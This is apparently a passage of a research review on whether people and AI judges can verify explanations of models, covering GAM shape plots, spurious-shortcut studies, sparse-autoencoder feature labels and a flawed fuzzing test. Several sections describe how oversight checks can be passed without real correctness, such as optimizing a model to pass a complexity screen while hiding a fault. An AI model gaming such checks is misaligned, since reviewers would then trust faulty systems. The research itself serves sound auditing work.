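The best defense of complexity scores is that they can be useful without guaranteeing anything. A developer could reject explanations that score too high for anyone to check, then test the rest with people. This use depends on a different claim, that reviewers will fail above some score. The potassium plot doesn't contradict that claim, because rejecting high-scoring explanations doesn't assume that simple plots are safe.

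The evidence for a screen can also be simpler. If a hospital has four hours for a review, a readmission model with 4,000 terms leaves 3.6 seconds for each term. Hegselmann and colleagues needed nearly three minutes per function. The hospital can conclude without an experiment that its doctors will not get through the model. Krishnamoorthy made this kind of judgment about a model with 1,247 inspection units, concluding that checking it requires automated tools.

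A screen can still give the wrong result if the score counts things people do not read one by one, such as the steps in an EBM's plots. The number of plots multiplied by a realistic time per plot would be a better basis.

The bigger risk comes from training models to get a good score. A developer who minimized kinks could smooth away the sign of a fault, such as the sudden drop in risk at the filled-in oxygen value. The model would then pass the screen with a fault that was harder to see. The risk is smaller if the developer sets a generous cutoff, uses it only to reject extreme cases and does not keep adjusting the model to lower its score.

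### An experiment that could establish a limit

Researchers could test a limit by extending the experiment described earlier, in which doctors look for planted faults in shape plots. They could start with a GAM that a panel of specialists has already reviewed. Besides reversing some effects, they could change a curve over part of its range or make an effect three times too large. Reviewers would see the whole model.

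The researchers would have to vary the number of kinks per plot separately from the number of plots. One design would combine three model sizes (10, 40 and 80 plots) with two levels of kinks per plot, giving six versions. Each version should contain only a few faults, because reviewers who expect half the plots to be wrong will check them differently. With three faulty plots in each model and 20 doctors per version, the experiment would need 120 doctors and yield 60 judgments of faulty plots per version. If doctors truly caught 95% of the faulty plots, the experiment would estimate that rate to within about six percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some doctors were much better than others.

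Each level of complexity also needs many different faults, because some faults are easier to find than others with the same score. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found something similar when AI agents, instead of people, tried to recover decision rules that researchers had trained into models. The depth of a rule's decision tree did not fully capture its complexity, because some deep rules gave nearly the same answers as a rule with a single condition. A measure of how closely a rule matched a single-condition rule correlated strongly with how accurately the agents recovered it.

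After the review, the researchers should ask the doctors about the relevant facts in plain words, such as whether very low potassium is dangerous. A doctor who knew the fact but approved the plot must have misread it, overlooked the problem or failed to act on it. A doctor who didn't know the fact would probably have missed the fault in any format. If doctors who know the facts approve more faulty plots as the plots become more complex, complexity is a real obstacle to checking. Simplifying the plots will do little good if most of the mistaken approvals come from doctors who don't know the facts.

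Another group should look for the faults without the plots, using only the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines debugging utility as the chance that people fix an error with an explanation minus the chance that they fix it without one. A similar measure works for finding faults. If doctors find 70% of the faults with the plots and 40% without them, the plots add 30 percentage points.

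The researchers should choose C from one half of the data and test it on new plots and new doctors, since a cutoff chosen to fit one set of results usually looks better on that set than on others. Even then, no experiment can show that reviewers are reliable for every explanation below C. If reviewers were reliable on all 59 of a random sample of 59 explanations, the researchers could be 95% confident that the limit holds for at least 95% of similar explanations. Deciding whether reviewers are reliable on even one explanation takes many judgments, so this test would require a much larger study than the one with 120 doctors.

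## Whether the findings hold for neural networks and language models

An explanation of a neural network, unlike a GAM's shape plots, is usually an approximation, so the reviewer also has to judge whether it is faithful to the network.

Reviewers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to a network just by reading it. Two explanations of one prediction can be equally clear and still disagree, as different versions of Shapley values can in the fraud-review study. To learn which is faithful, somebody has to run the network and compare its behavior with each explanation. The difficulties reviewers had with shape plots, such as inventing reasons for an odd curve, can also arise with neural networks and language models.

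### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

Image models sometimes learn shortcuts. For example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut they haven't been told about (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

The researchers trained the shortcuts into their models, so they knew the right answers. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. A model counted as relying on a signal like this tag if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

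In the study with people, 200 participants judged models that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of these explanations:

- An attribution map highlights the parts of the image that matter most to the prediction.
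- Concept scores measure how sensitive the model is to concepts that the user has chosen, such as floppy ears.
- A training-example ranking lists the training images with the most influence on the prediction.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
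|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants rated the faulty model 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for these participants. That conclusion is slightly too harsh on attribution maps and concept scores, because participants who used them rated the faulty model one point below the normal one. Participants who used training examples gave both models the same rating.

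Among the participants who knew about possible signals, only those with concept scores rejected the faulty model. Knowing about the signals may also have caused false alarms, since the normal model's rating fell from 4 to 3 among people with concept scores and people with no explanation.

Prior knowledge matters partly because a concept score covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test, and an attribution map can highlight a tag only if the reviewer picks an image that has one.

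Even then, the map may not accurately reflect what the model relies on. The researchers compared maps with an ideal map that put all the importance on the signal, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. On dog pictures with the tag, one mapping method scored 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that ignored it, so a reader who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. The gap was larger on the hand X-rays, where the scores were 0.66 and 0.53.

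*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all, and proposed a score for how well a method reveals them. A good score would show that the explanations contain the information, but people might still overlook it.

More recent studies give little reason to think that people have become better at this. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people judged explanations of how an AI system represented scenes. Participants did not seem to notice when a system used irrelevant background features as well as relevant ones, which is a sign of overfitting, though they did not favor such a system either. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a crowdsourced experiment on whether persuasive extras, such as accuracy statistics, can make a biased model seem fair and useful.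 According to the paper's title, they can.

### Predicting what a network will do

Explanations of neural networks also help people less with simulation than one might expect. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year.

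In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the network's prediction for it, then predicted what the network would do with an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The researchers balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by guessing the true answer instead of the network's.

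Without explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they had explanations. The first two columns of figures split the responses by dataset, and the last two split the same responses by test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, which weights a few features | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
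| Anchor, a rule that usually guarantees the prediction | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype, a similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary, edits that would flip the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could also have missed useful effects. Practice may account for some of the gains, because no group repeated the test without explanations.

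One of the movie reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the Anchor rule gave that word as the condition for the prediction. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help students predict the network's output. The prediction changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct across all types of explanation.

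Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A developer therefore can't find out whether explanations work by asking reviewers to rate them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes image experiments in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

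### Labels for a network's internal features

Researchers also try to explain what happens inside a network by giving each neuron or feature a short text label, such as "pets", for the inputs that activate it. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

Software usually labels a feature by running many texts or images through the network, collecting those that activate the feature most strongly, and having a language model describe what they have in common. A language model often scores the description too. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes a method in which the model checks whether a new passage that also activates the feature fits the meaning of the top passages. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o produces the description and the score together, using only the top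 passages.

A label can fit all the top examples and still be wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. The test set has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat. A rater who sees only those three pictures will agree that "animal" describes them all, but the label wrongly implies that the neuron also responds to the other three.

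Three scores distinguish the possible labels for a neuron. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
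| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Showing raters only the top examples measures recall, so if the correct label is "pet", the broader label "animal" scores just as well. Precision has the opposite weakness, because the narrower label "dog" also gets a maximum score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking that the score fell. Only five passed, including intersection over union (IoU) and the ordinary correlation coefficient.

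A one-word label such as "animal" would pass any reasonable complexity limit, and everyone can understand it. Reviewers still have difficulty checking it because the evidence against it is in pictures they haven't seen.

### People rating the labels

In a second study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people help test labels across all inputs. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 pictures, and selected the pictures that showed the concept. The researchers, not the workers, assessed whether the label was faithful by correlating the workers' selections with the neuron's activity.

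Even on this simple task, workers were wrong about 13% of the time for clear concepts such as lizards. That error rate matters a great deal when a concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a lizard, a worker with this error rate would select about 9 of them and about 129 of the other 990, so only about 6% of the selected pictures would contain a lizard.

The researchers reduced the problem by choosing informative pictures and combining the ratings with a computer model's estimates. They then evaluated 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, with labels from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image models. The average correlation between label and activity ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 across the methods, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two methods that used language models to write labels did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two methods focus too much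 on the strongest activations and produce labels that are too specific.

These correlations are low, partly because the workers made mistakes and each label was limited to one concept. The researchers also suggest that language models may be better at labeling the features of sparse autoencoders, which tend to have a single meaning. The results therefore do not show how good the labels of language-model features are.

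In other studies, people judge whether labels are plausible. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing the system's own scores. One annotator's pass-or-fail decisions matched the system's on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) had people write their own descriptions of features in image models, then measured how similar the descriptions were. Agreement is useful evidence that a feature has a clear meaning, but people can agree on an inaccurate label. For example, six people looking at the pet neuron's top pictures might all choose "animal".

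### Explanations that a language model writes

Language models can also write explanations of tables of data. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, built a system in which a language model reads the cases that a simpler model predicts worst, then writes a formula to correct the errors and a short explanation of why the formula works. One task was to predict how much protein a mixture of chemicals will produce. The simpler model predicted too little when NAD and spermidine were both plentiful, so the language model added a term that multiplies the two and explained it as a synergy between them.

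Like a shape plot, the formula is faithful because the system uses it to calculate predictions, but the accompanying explanation of the chemistry may still be false.

Two people without expertise in the subjects rated 230 of these explanations, covering income, school social groups and types of animal. The explanations averaged 4.1 for readability and 3.6 for plausibility on five-point scales. A panel of three AI judges gave slightly higher scores, and the people's preferences matched the panel's on 196 of the 230 items (85%).

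A separate test used 100 deliberately flawed explanations from the protein task, which the language model wrote after the researchers had shuffled the names of the chemicals in its data. In one case, the model wrote the same explanation about NAD and spermidine, although the columns with those names held two other substances. The raters flagged 80 of the 100 explanations as inconsistent with the true chemicals, while each AI judge flagged between 55 and 69.

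This suggests that people can often spot an explanation that doesn't match its data, but the 80% figure may include false alarms. In a smaller version of the test, the explanations contradicted the true chemicals in only three of five runs. If about 60 of the 100 were inconsistent, at least 20 of the raters' 80 flags were false alarms. Rezaei and Krishnan acknowledge that the raters may have flagged too many, and don't report how often they flagged sound explanations.

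They also state that the ratings show only that the explanations are readable and seem plausible. Checking whether the explanations are correct requires experts, and perhaps experiments. For example, the false explanation about NAD and spermidine, which came from data with shuffled names, sounded just like the one from the correctly labeled data, so a reader who didn't know about the shuffling would have had no reason to object.

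### Making claims about mechanisms auditable

Labels are one part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a network. Its claims are often causal, for example that certain components make a language model complete a sentence with the right name. Researchers test such claims with activation patching. They run the network on two prompts, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes as expected.

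A change after patching shows that the patch had an effect. To conclude that the component normally does this job, researchers also have to assume that the patch did not activate another pathway that would otherwise have stayed inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which this kind of reasoning failed. Patching the direction of activity that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it, so the effect was not unique to the supposed feature.

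Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers on mechanistic interpretability had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. However, the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether such a section existed. A separate audit of ten papers also found no such section, and it is better evidence because its single coder searched the main texts. Still, six of those ten papers discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere, and the sample was not random.

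The coders of the 30 papers also had trouble agreeing on how much each paper disclosed (Krippendorff's alpha 0.14). They differed on whether an informal remark about limitations counted as stating an assumption. Lin and Liu take this as another reason for clear disclosure. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

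*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed results and criticisms at any time. The community would turn lessons from these posts into guidelines, and software would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

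They suggest checks such as running a method on a random network to see whether it still produces convincing explanations, and reporting results on random examples as well as favorable ones. They warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigor.

Both proposals would give reviewers the evidence behind an explanation, which the rater of the "animal" label lacked. Neither proposal included a test of whether reviewers find more faults when they have this evidence. The evidence would also give them more to read, and somebody would still have to judge whether an assumption is reasonable.

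Some faults may be easier to find by experimenting on the network directly than by reviewing an explanation. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers by finding examples where a suspicious cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose a classifier labels 40% of negative reviews with an exclamation mark as positive, but only 10% of those without one. That gap is evidence of a shortcut, and the method then edits texts to test whether the cue causes the prediction. This avoids having to judge whether an explanation is faithful, but it can only find cues that a person or program has proposed.

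### Checking the AI judges

AI judges are attractive because networks have so many parts that paying people to check them all is expensive. Even after reducing their costs, Oikarinen and colleagues paid human raters $0.72 per label. At that price, checking labels for the 2,048 neurons in one layer of an image model would cost about $1,500, and checking labels for a million features would cost $720,000.

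Several studies have found that AI judges give much the same answers as people. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated an AI judge's task on 30 features, and 97.3% of the judge's predictions matched theirs, although the resulting feature scores correlated less closely, at 0.74. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on 100 features and found only small differences in most scores. This is good evidence that an AI judge can replace a person on the same task. But if the task shows only the examples that activate a feature most strongly, the judge will approve an inaccurate explanation such as "animal" as readily as a person would.

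The test itself can also be faulty. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines a common test called fuzzing. An AI judge reads a feature's label and several short text snippets, each with some words or parts of words marked, and decides for each snippet whether the marked text fits the label. Only some of the snippets activate the feature. The judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on snippets that activate the feature and its accuracy on those that don't. A high score is supposed to mean that the label is good.

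Chen found that the software placed more marks in the snippets that did not activate the feature, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and used the same number in all such snippets within a test. A simple rule, answering "no" whenever a snippet had that number of marks, scored 0.969 on 500 features of the language model GPT-2 without using any labels, while the AI judges scored 0.838. That rule requires the number in advance, but another that estimates it from the marks scored 0.902 on 500 different features, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

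Chen found that neither of two AI judges followed the number of marks, so the judges were not necessarily exploiting the flaw. Chen also did not show that published comparisons between sets of features are wrong. When Chen used natural stretches of text without these clues, another AI system's predictions of a feature's activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity. The correlation fell to 0.013 when labels were shuffled between features, so the labels contained real information. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score that a rule can achieve without using the label.

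AI judges may also share blind spots with the models that write the explanations. Rezaei and Krishnan used three judges from different companies but caution that all three were probably trained on similar text. A judge that can run experiments, like the language model that audited clinical models by querying them, has an advantage over one that only reads explanations.

Developers could have an AI judge screen every label and people check a sample, but they would need to know the judge's error rates. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 1,700 labels for people to review and pass 8,300, of which 200, or 2.4%, would be wrong. If it actually flagged only 55% of the wrong labels, 450 would get through. Developers can measure these rates by mixing labels they know are wrong with labels they have tested on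 a wide range of inputs.
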